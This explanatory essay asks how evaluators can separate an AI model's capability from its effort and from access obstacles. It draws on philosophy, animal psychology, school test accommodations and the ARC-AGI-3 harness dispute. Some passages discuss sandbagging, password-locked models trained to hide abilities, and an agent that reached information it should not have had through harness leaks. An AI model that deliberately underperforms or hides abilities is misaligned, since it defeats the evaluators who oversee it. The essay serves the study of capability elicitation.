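Philosophers have long analysed human ability in terms of trying. On this view, someone has the ability to swim if they would swim if they tried. The conditional account of capability adapts this idea to machine-learning models. On this account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. The account disregards failures when the model didn't try and successes that were accidental.

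On this account, a language model counts as trying to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. To test whether a model is trying to add 23 + 34, an evaluator can change the problem to 24 + 34, which should change the answer, or reword it as "the sum of 23 and 34", which shouldn't. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets the original problem right, but its answer doesn't change with the numbers. The evaluator discards such outputs and calculates the success rate from the rest.

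This test can err in both directions. A model that adds badly may answer 57 to one wording of a problem and 58 to another. The inconsistency is evidence of poor skill, but under this test it counts as a sign that the model isn't trying. Another model may add perfectly but deliberately report one more than the true sum. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it counts as trying and failing.

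Defenders of the account can reply that the test is only one way to find the best explanation, and that evaluators can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, decodes an agent's representation of its surroundings and its planned moves from its internal activations. The account also requires success only under some conditions, so a different prompt that made the second model report true sums would show that it has the ability.

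An older objection, associated with the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm, concerns people who are unable to try. Someone with a paralysing fear of spiders would succeed in picking one up if they tried, but they can't bring themselves to try, so it seems wrong to say that they can do it. Kittle (2023) offers an explanation of why this objection is so powerful in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. The equivalent for a language model would be safety training so thorough that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. The simple account implies that the model can still write it. One reply is to require that the model have a real chance of making the attempt. That seems right for people who can only prompt the model, but someone who can retrain it may be able to restore that chance.

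*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines capability without mentioning trying. It compares capability to the fragility of a glass, which we measure by finding the force that breaks it. A capability is a pattern in how success changes with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while a propensity is a pattern in how behaviour changes with incentives. An evaluator should vary demands and incentives separately. This gives clearer instructions for an experiment, but effort can still confound the result, because a model that held back only on long sums would produce the same falling curve as one that was worse at them.

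### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one

Evaluators who suspect a hidden ability can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). But this produces a different model, whose success may come from the new training. The amount of training needed helps show whether the ability was already there. If training on one correct answer to a chemistry question raises the score on a whole exam, the model must already have had most of the knowledge, because that answer doesn't contain the information needed for the other questions.

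In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to fully recover a hidden ability without the password, and sometimes unlocked other abilities too. Greenblatt and Roger warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any human.

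*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examines how much of a model has to be adjusted to change its behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 has a known tendency to express distress, and adjusting 5% of the trainable parameters brought this out about as strongly as adjusting all of them. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. This fits the idea that revealing an existing behaviour takes less change than creating a new one. But Gemma could presumably write Greek already and only had to learn the habit of answering in it, so the result may not apply to skills. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of teaching and elicitation, which could help researchers test whether it does.

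In many cases, training will both reveal abilities a model already had and create new ones. For example, a model may know every step of a procedure but need training to combine them. That training reveals its knowledge of the steps and creates the ability to carry out the whole procedure.

### Two agents that fail the same task

Suppose an evaluator gives two agents four blocks and a device that takes noisy measurements of height, as in one of the tasks from Everitt and colleagues. The instruction is "build a tower from two blocks", but only the tallest possible tower earns credit. There are six pairs, so a random choice succeeds about 17% of the time. Agent A doesn't know that height matters and stacks the nearest two blocks. Agent B guesses that height matters and measures each block ten times, but it mixes up the readings. The evaluator then changes the instruction and the difficulty separately,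 with results like these:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 17% | 17% |
| Instruction asks for the tallest tower | 90% | 17% |
| Exact heights supplied, goal unstated | 17% | 100% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

Stating the goal helps only Agent A, which shows that it had the skill but didn't know the goal. Supplying the heights helps only Agent B, which had trouble measuring them. A list of heights alone might reveal the goal, so the evaluator should also include irrelevant facts such as colours and weights.

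Now suppose Agent C understands the goal and can measure accurately, but takes only one reading per block. Like Agent B, it gains nothing from a clearer goal and benefits from exact heights. The evaluator can tell them apart by asking each agent only to estimate a block's height, which Agent C does well and Agent B does badly. Everitt and colleagues made this comparison and found that every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task. They measure how fully a model uses its skills as

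(actual result − random result) / (result its measured skills allow − random result)

If random towers average 15.0 cm, the agent's measuring skill would allow 16.8 cm, and its towers average 15.9 cm, the figure is 0.5, because the agent achieved half the possible gain over random. The correction for the sensor ceiling has the same form, but here the agent's own skills set the upper limit. Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks.

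Changing the incentive also helps to identify Agent C. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when prompted to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured skills allowed. So if an agent doesn't respond to encouragement, that is only weak evidence that it is already doing its best.

The comparison assumes that the agent tries its best when it only has to estimate heights. If Agent C held back there too, it would look just like Agent B. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone never determines a unique combination of objective and planning ability. For example, an agent that skilfully builds the shortest tower acts exactly like one that wants the tallest and gets every decision backwards. Preferring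 the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, so the evaluator needs a further assumption about the agent. Giving Agent B a few correct demonstrations would provide more evidence. If its measurements improved at once, it probably had the skill all along, but if they stayed poor after long training, it more likely lacked the skill.

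## How have animal psychologists and school examiners separated ability from access?

Giving Agent B the exact heights shows what it can do when it doesn't have to measure anything. Animal psychologists use the same approach, but their subjects can't read instructions and have different hands, eyes and appetites from the people who design the tests.

In one version of a popular story, told in Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, gibbons failed to use a thin stick to move a banana within reach, though chimpanzees and some monkeys did it easily. People thought these small, tree-swinging apes backward until Benjamin Beck realised that their hooked hands were bad at handling the stick. However, the primatologist Frans de Waal, whose book retells the story, told Mirsky (2016), in *Different Minds*, that the task was to pull strings. That fits Beck's 1967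 experiment, which used strings and no sticks.

Beck tied pieces of banana to strings on a table outside the cage. A gibbon's long hands make it hard to pick up a string that lies flat, so he raised the ends of the strings. Four hungry gibbons reached through the wire mesh to solve a series of problems. In the simplest, they only had to pull the string, which took about nine seconds on average. In the hardest, one end of the string was fixed to the mesh and the other went around a peg. Pulling the loose end did nothing, and pulling the fixed end moved the food further away before bringing it closer. All four gibbons solved this problem, in 94 seconds on average, and Beck thought they had done at least as well as chimpanzees in earlier experiments.

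Every string had raised ends, so the experiment doesn't show how badly the same gibbons would have done with strings that lay flat. It also doesn't show how much they understood. When Beck laid out a string that wasn't attached to the food, all four pulled it. He thought they were interested in the string itself, but they may not have grasped that it had to be attached. Before 11 of the 12 solutions to the hardest problem, the gibbon pulled the wrong end, often repeatedly.

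Gibbons can also use at least one stick-like tool. In *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, Mootnick, Anderson and Cunningham (2006) found that hoolock gibbons without specific training raked in food in less than 90 seconds the first time they had the chance.

### Contextual variables

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman called such obstacles contextual variables. These are features of the test situation, other than the ability in question, that could explain why one species does better than another. His 1965 examples were "sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger, or attractiveness of reward".

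The *Scientific American* article *The Evolution of Intelligence* describes experiments in which an animal learns that one of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches which one does. Rats usually adapt faster with each switch, but the fish in these experiments did not. The article presents such differences between species as differences in kind, but the fish may just have been less hungry.

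Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, points out that it makes no sense to ask whether a fish and a rat are equally hungry. Bitterman's method of systematic variation avoids the question by testing both species at many levels of food deprivation. If the fish fail the task at every level and the rats succeed across a wide range, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference, because the difference remains whichever levels are compared. The experimenter can then vary the size of the reward, the brightness of the lights and other conditions in the same way.

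An experiment on gibbons' memory shows why the range matters. In 1962 Berkson had four gibbons rank 15 foods, then tested how well they remembered where food was. After 20 seconds, they chose correctly 80% of the time when the reward was raisins, their favourite, but less than half the time when it was celery. An experimenter who used only celery would have concluded that gibbons have poor memories.

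Changing the materials can even reverse a ranking. In 1973 Parker gave several species two unfamiliar objects and counted how often they touched them. Gibbons touched a metal bar 171 times on average and macaques about 62, but gibbons touched a knotted rope 96 times and macaques about 185. Testing with only one of the objects would have shown a clear but misleading difference in curiosity between the two species.

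Macphail says psychologists rarely use systematic variation because it means repeating an experiment under many conditions. They tend to assume that the result would have been the same, but he gives an example where it may not have been. Rats that ran down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms didn't slow down when the reward fell to four. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations about rewards and fish don't.

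But rats don't always react this way either. When researchers replaced a strong sugar solution with a weak one, rats that pressed a lever did, but rats running in an alley didn't become slower than the comparison group. A later experiment by Bitterman himself showed that goldfish can form the kind of association he had said they couldn't. The original goldfish result may still be correct, but it now seems to reflect one procedure rather than a limit on what fish can learn.

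### An endless list of confounds

Researchers can never test every contextual variable because, as Macphail objected in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), "there is no finite catalogue" of the ones that might matter. He proposed that, until someone proves otherwise, we should assume that all non-human vertebrate species are equally intelligent.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, reply that some confounds are much more plausible than others. An apparatus that prevents an animal from taking in a picture properly is a good explanation for a species' failure, while few people would blame slightly smaller pictures. But they agree with Macphail that psychologists have often overlooked important variables.

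The best example from animal psychology is a matching task for pigeons. The bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to peck whichever of two other pictures matches it. The experimenter later switches to new pictures to find out whether the bird has learned a general rule or memorised the displays. Monkeys coped well with new pictures, but early studies found little good evidence that pigeons could. Then researchers varied how many times the birds had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new pictures, while birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded.

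A second team required 20 pecks, but its pigeons still failed. It had trained them with only two pictures, whereas the first team had used three. Two pictures can produce only four displays, which are easy to memorise, but three can produce 12. When the second team used three pictures and 20 pecks, pigeons did as well as monkeys that had needed only two pictures and one response. The pigeons and monkeys also failed on similar kinds of new pictures, which makes it more likely that both species were doing something similar.

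These results show a weakness in varying one condition at a time. Requiring twenty pecks didn't help birds trained with two pictures, and using three pictures didn't help birds that pecked once, so a researcher who tried each change separately would have wrongly ruled out both.

It's also debatable whether the pigeons' extra requirements count as obstacles. A monkey finds the general rule without them, and this readiness could be part of intelligence. Colombo and Scarf come close to this view when they conclude that species differ mainly in how much care an experimenter must take over contextual variables. The same question arises when a language model solves a problem only in a carefully designed harness.

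In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas proposes ruling out many confounds at once by keeping the kind of stimulus, the response and the reward the same and raising only the difficulty. If an animal succeeds at one level and fails at the next, poor eyesight or lack of appetite can't easily explain the failure. Fatigue could, but the experimenter can check for it by returning to the easier level.

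Thomas applied this reasoning to rats that had to pick the odd one out of three objects. Each of 300 problems had five trials with the same objects. The rats never did better than chance on the first trial, when only the idea of oddness could help them. They did better than chance on the second trial, so they could tell the objects apart and wanted the reward.

This is strong evidence that the rats weren't using a concept of oddness, but a harder level can also add a new obstacle. On the first trial a rat has to compare all three objects, whereas on the second it can remember which one was rewarded. Zentall (2021), in *[24] Revisited* describes pigeons that learned little when they had to find the odd one among three stimuli. They learned quickly with five stimuli and very quickly with 25, although a random peck would then be right only 4% of the time. The odd item stands out more from a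 uniform background. That may have removed an obstacle to using the concept, or it may have let the birds succeed without the concept, by noticing whatever caught their eye.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, also argue against Macphail from the pattern across species. If contextual variables explained every difference, they reason, distantly related species should differ most, because their senses and bodies have least in common. But great apes, parrots and crows can all keep track of food inside a closed container that moves behind screens, while several of their closer relatives can't. Some of the species that fail can follow the food when it stays visible, so they evidently understand the basic situation. This doesn't rule out every confound, but it would be an odd coincidence if one test suited parrots and chimpanzees but not doves.

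### Identical tasks and adapted tasks

Researchers who want to compare two species can give both the same task or adapt the task to each. Bastos and Taylor call these options "equally problematic".

A study of 36 species used identical tasks to measure self-control. In one task, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched a person move it to another. Animals that went back to the old place counted as lacking self-control. But a bird may not know how to follow a human hand. New Caledonian crows did badly until researchers trained them to keep track of hands, after which they did about as well as great apes. During training, the crows watched a hand put food into one of several cups among other movements, so they may also have learned something about the task itself.

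Tasks made for monkeys also understated what rats could learn. Zentall describes experiments in which animals solved a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects. Monkeys learned to repeat a choice that had been rewarded and abandon one that hadn't, until they were right about 98% of the time on the second trial of a new problem. Rats reached only about 75%, averaged over later trials. When other researchers used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys.

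Adapting the task creates a different difficulty, because a small change can alter what the animal has to work out. In the trap-tube task, an ape uses a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a hole. Apes learned much faster when experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. They also passed a control test in which the tube was upside down and the hole no longer mattered. If one species had pushed and another had pulled, their scores could have differed greatly even if both understood holes equally well.

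The same test format may also help one species and hinder another. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, list studies in which animals had to choose the larger of two quantities. Baboons and long-tailed macaques did better when the items were inedible, but brown capuchins did better with food, so neither version would be fair to all three species.

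Schubiger and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison. Every animal must be able to perceive the materials and handle the apparatus, and must be motivated enough to pay attention. Researchers can often arrange the first two. Most male marmosets can't distinguish red from green, for example, so experimenters have used blue and yellow, or black and white. Motivation is harder to control. After a long series of harder memory tests, marmosets did worse on a very easy one than they had before the series, probably because they had lost interest.

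De Waal told Mirsky about an experiment in which monkeys had to identify objects by touch. The monkeys would happily do 100 or 200 trials. Two young chimpanzees did 10 or 20 perfectly and then wanted to play, so their overall results were worse. De Waal suspects they lost interest because they were more intelligent. The scores can't confirm that, but the chimpanzees' perfect early trials show that they could do the task.

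Bastos and Taylor recommend a baseline task that uses the same materials but doesn't require the ability in question. If a crow can follow a hand to a cup, its later failure to resist the old cup is better evidence about self-control. Baselines let researchers use different tasks for different species and still show that each animal met the basic requirements. But baselines test only for obstacles the researcher thought of, so they don't fully answer Macphail. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that such obstacles are a minor source of error if researchers control for them properly. But they report that researchers have rarely checked whether animal tests measure what they are supposed to, so it's often unclear whether the controls were good enough.

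### Accommodations and modifications in schools

School examiners choose between identical and adapted tests every year, and the results affect whether pupils graduate. They call a change to a test an accommodation if it removes a barrier to taking the test without changing the ability tested, and a modification if it changes what the test measures. In the terms introduced earlier, an accommodation makes up for a missing access skill, while a modification helps with a target skill.

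The same help can be an accommodation in one test and a modification in another, depending on what the test is meant to measure. If someone reads a mathematics problem aloud to a pupil with dyslexia, the pupil still has to do the mathematics, so the help is an accommodation. Reading a passage aloud in a reading test is a modification if the test is meant to show whether pupils can turn print into words, but it may be an accommodation if the test is meant to show only whether they understand a story. Many reading tests are meant to measure both, so examiners have to decide which ability they care about before they can classify the help.

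Examiners also look for evidence in the scores. The interaction hypothesis makes two predictions about a good accommodation: it raises the scores of pupils who face the barrier, and it makes no difference to pupils who don't. A weaker version, known as differential boost, requires only that the first group gain more. The size of the boost is

(gain of pupils with the barrier) − (gain of other pupils)

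Here are invented average scores for two tests, each given with and without reading aloud:

| | Standard | Read aloud | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: pupils with dyslexia | 50 | 64 | 14 |
| Mathematics: other pupils | 72 | 74 | 2 |
| Word reading: pupils with dyslexia | 20 | 95 | 75 |
| Word reading: other pupils | 90 | 95 | 5 |

The boost is 12 points in mathematics, which suggests that reading was holding back the pupils with dyslexia. It is 70 points in word reading, but there the help did the tested work for them. People who lack a skill gain most when someone supplies it, whether it is a target skill or an access skill. A large differential boost therefore shows that the help made up for something one group lacked, but examiners still have to judge whether the test was meant to measure it.

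The boost can also be misleading when some pupils are close to full marks. The other pupils in the word-reading test could have gained at most ten points, however much they benefited from the help. A harder test might have shown a smaller boost.

Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005), in *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities*, reviewed 28 empirical studies of the interaction hypothesis. Extra time tended to help pupils with and without disabilities, which contradicts the strict version of the hypothesis, but pupils with disabilities tended to gain more. The reviewers proposed revising the hypothesis along the lines of differential boost. Both groups may have gained because the normal time limit was too short for many pupils. If the test isn't meant to measure speed, giving everyone more time would be better than giving it to a few.

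A randomised experiment by Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2006), *Effects of Accommodations on High-Stakes Testing for Students With Reading Disabilities*, came close to the strict prediction. In the experiment, 182 third-grade pupils in Texas, half of whom had trouble reading individual words, took a state reading test either in the standard way or with help. Pupils who got help heard the proper nouns, questions and answer options read aloud and took the test over two sessions. Only the pupils who had trouble reading words benefited. Their odds of passing were seven times as high with the help, which would raise a pass rate of 10% to about 44%.

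Random assignment matters here because a pupil who took the same test twice would remember some of it. The experiment can't show which part of the help worked, since pupils received all of it together. Pupils still had to read the passages themselves, apart from the names, so the test still measured some reading of print. Someone who thinks the tested skill also includes reading the questions could accept all the numbers and still call the help a modification.

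### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators can run experiments that would be impossible with pupils or gibbons. They can start every run from the same copy of a model, with no memory of earlier runs, so one model can take the same test in every configuration. They can also repeat each run to measure how much scores vary by chance, without having to schedule tests around hunger as they might with animals.

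This makes systematic variation much more practical. Lewis's experiment, for example, used three sizes of context window, and testing only one would have hidden how much the gap between the two harnesses depends on window size. Thomas's method works too. If a model submits answers to easy questions in the required format, the format alone probably doesn't explain why it fails on harder ones. But harder tasks often take more steps and fill more of the window, so here too, raising the difficulty may add a new obstacle.

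Some confounds are easier to equate than hunger, though not perfectly. An evaluator can give two models the same number of tokens, but models divide text into tokens differently, so the same budget may hold more text for one than for the other. Macphail's endless list also remains a problem. An evaluator can list the settings of a harness, but ten settings with three values each make 59,049 configurations, and the number of ways to word a prompt is unlimited.

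School research depends on a fairly stable population. The third-graders in the Texas experiment represent many other children, and next year's third-graders will learn to read in much the same way. AI systems don't form such a population. Developers replace models within months, and many models are modified versions of earlier ones, so ten models may provide much less independent evidence than ten pupils. Findings can also differ sharply between models of the same generation. For example, Python helped o3 a great deal with picture puzzles but hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

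Evaluators also don't agree on which skills count as access skills. Schools can diagnose dyslexia with a separate test, and they have long experience with large print, extra time and people who read the questions aloud. For an AI agent, it's unclear whether writing valid JSON, remembering a long conversation or noticing that a command keeps failing is an access skill or part of the ability being tested.

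An evaluator can still use the design of the Texas experiment by measuring a suspected access skill separately. For grid puzzles, the evaluator could ask each model to copy some grids exactly, then run all the models on the puzzles with and without a grid-editing tool. If copying errors were the obstacle, models that copy poorly should gain much more from the tool than models that copy well. The tool should only be able to change cells, because a tool that runs any code could also search for the puzzle's rule, and then models that copy well might gain too.

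## Should every system be tested in the same setup or in the one that suits it?

AI evaluators, like animal psychologists and school examiners, have to choose between giving everyone the same test and adapting it to each test-taker. In 2026 they argued publicly about this choice over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another.

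### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games of at least six levels, in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal, so the player has to work them out by acting. People play on a screen, while models usually receive each frame as text, with one symbol per cell.

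The score rewards economy. For each level that a model completes, it is

(human actions / model's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. That figure comes from ten members of the public who tried each game. The foundation ranks those who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the upper-middle one, for example the third of five. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes.

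A score of 100% means matching a fairly efficient player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

The models are told only that they are playing a game and should win, not how it is scored. A model that explores thoroughly, like the maze agent that checked every side passage, can therefore lose points for using actions it was never told to save. The human testers had no financial reason to save actions either, because the foundation paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took.

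### A harness that solved one game and not another

The foundation divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for a contest. When the benchmark launched, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%.

The foundation gave all the models the same prompt and no tools, explaining that a specially built harness can contain its designers' solutions. To demonstrate this, it published a harness that replays moves people had made and so scores 100% on every public game, whatever the model's ability.

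It also reported a more realistic test, using a harness that a Duke University team built before the launch while working with only three of the public games. The harness let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with the harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

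The harness helped with one game but not another, and neither was among the three that the team had worked with. This is evidence that its benefits carry over unevenly to new games.

It is also unclear how much of the 97.1% is due to the model and how much to the harness. Opus 4.6 scored zero without the harness, so the result is not due to the model alone. But the harness's designers had not seen TR87, so they can't have built in its solution. The model still had to decide what to look for in its record, write the code and infer the rules. The most natural reading is that it could work out the game but needed help keeping track of enough of its history. If so, the harness removed an obstacle to measuring inference, but it also did part of what a test of memory management would measure.

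The foundation also concluded that reading the text frames had not been the obstacle. This is less certain, because a model with Python can use code to find the objects in a grid, much as o3 used computer-vision software on picture puzzles.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general harness that the Duke team built later. It saves every frame and move in a text file that the model can search with code. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, averaged 97.4% on the 25 public games in this harness, counting the better run where a game was played twice. No game can score above 100%, so Fable 5 must have earned at least a third of the points on BP35 to reach that average. The earlier zero was therefore at least partly due to the model, the first harness or both. However, Fable 5 came out after the public games, so its training may have included them.

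### Two settings that tripled a score

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public set. The company's researchers found these scores surprisingly low and looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but it had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. Fox and colleagues' agents typically took more than 150 moves to finish even the shortest of the games they completed regularly.

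An ideal player could do without a model's old reasoning, which contains nothing about the game that wasn't already in the frames, but it couldn't fully replace the information in the deleted frames.

The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when space runs short. The score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Because both settings were turned on together, we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but anyone can check the result because the public games and the settings are openly available.

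The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general-purpose settings fair if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and they were available to every user of the API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies use different settings, but could accept this if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

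Chollet's distinction easily separates replayed human moves from retained reasoning, but PRO-LONG is harder to classify. It grew out of work on ARC-AGI-3, which seems to rule it out, but its prompt is only about 30 lines long and it also helps with NetHack, an older and much longer dungeon game. On NetHack, GPT-5.6's best result in five successive attempts averaged 24.5% with the saved log and 13.5% without it.

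Which techniques are allowed may also change. The foundation expects companies to put the best general ideas from outside harnesses behind their APIs, as OpenAI did with step-by-step prompting in o1. A forbidden technique could then become allowed because a different organisation runs it.

### Two scores for each model

By September the foundation was reporting two kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's developer designed for managing long conversations, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private set:

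| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter was cheaper too, at $17,332 against $26,098 for maximum effort.

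Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a milestone but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

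Newer models still scored higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%. Zvi Mowshowitz had put its score at 79% in November.

### Comparisons the scores allow

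| Model | Public set, official harness | Public set, OpenAI's settings | Semi-private set, Standard | Semi-private set, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 79–81% | – |

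Faisal doesn't name the set for the last three models, but the foundation uses the semi-private games for its leaderboard.

Two scores in the same column come from the same games under the same kind of harness, so they can be used to compare models. The rise from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra is an improvement at playing through the minimal interface. Two scores in the same row show the effect of the harness if they also come from the same set of games.

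Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin notes, this comparison credits the model with whatever the adapter contributed. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol and the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5 are even less comparable, because they differ in both the harness and the games. It isn't clear how to convert scores between the sets of games. In its April paper, the foundation called the public games easier than the private ones, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy lists them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public games.

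Even within a column, small differences could be chance because the foundation runs each setup only once. One example is the 3.4 points between extra-high and maximum effort in the Standard harness. It is also unclear why GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter. The models may be more alike in ability when they can retain their reasoning, or the games may then be too easy to separate them.

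### Four positions on the right setup

The case for a common minimal setup, such as the foundation's Standard harness, is that it shows how models compare when they all use the same bare interface. Chollet argues that a general intelligence should manage a new task without special help, since ordinary people can.

A common interface can suit one model better than another. If a company trains its model to build on earlier reasoning, a harness that deletes that reasoning puts the model at a greater disadvantage than a model that never relied on it. Strings that lay flat would have put Beck's gibbons at a similar disadvantage. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same testing procedure as far as possible, and people remember what they were thinking a move ago. In this respect, the adapter is arguably closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

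A minimal harness doesn't rule out human preparation either, because developers can prepare the model during training instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, says these results fit training on similar games, though they can't show what data Anthropic used.

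The native setup is the one a developer designed for its own model. ARC Prize now reports scores from this setup separately, and Chollet accepts it on the conditions he gave in July. It shows how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. But the score then also measures the developer's software, which is a problem if the score is meant to describe the model alone. If one company's compaction produces better summaries than another's, its model will look like the better player.

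Harness builders look for the best setup they can find. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness in which a model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, and 95.4% in Schema. Results like this show what someone can get out of a model with enough effort, which is what matters to people worried about misuse.

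The foundation raises the main objection, that such a score also measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. Two models' scores may differ only because more people have worked on harnesses for one of them. There is also no clear point at which to stop searching for a better harness, and the search encourages selective reporting. Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun every game on which Sol scored below 80, and kept the higher score. In Fox and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs in PRO-LONG, but taking its best run on each game raises the score to 60.1%.

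Powerful harnesses can also open shortcuts. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes earlier versions of a harness in which a coding agent could reach information it should not have had. Rodionov closed the known leaks and gave the agent no game-specific instructions or code.

The contest on the fully private games answers part of the foundation's objection. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal. In June the same team had won an interim prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, an approach that ARC Prize (2026) compares to the Duke harness. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can thus do well on games their designers have never seen, though this doesn't show that they would do well at anything else.

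OpenAI advises people comparing models to rely on evaluations whose settings match those of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, because those scores come closest to what users will experience. This is the right test for someone deciding which product to buy.

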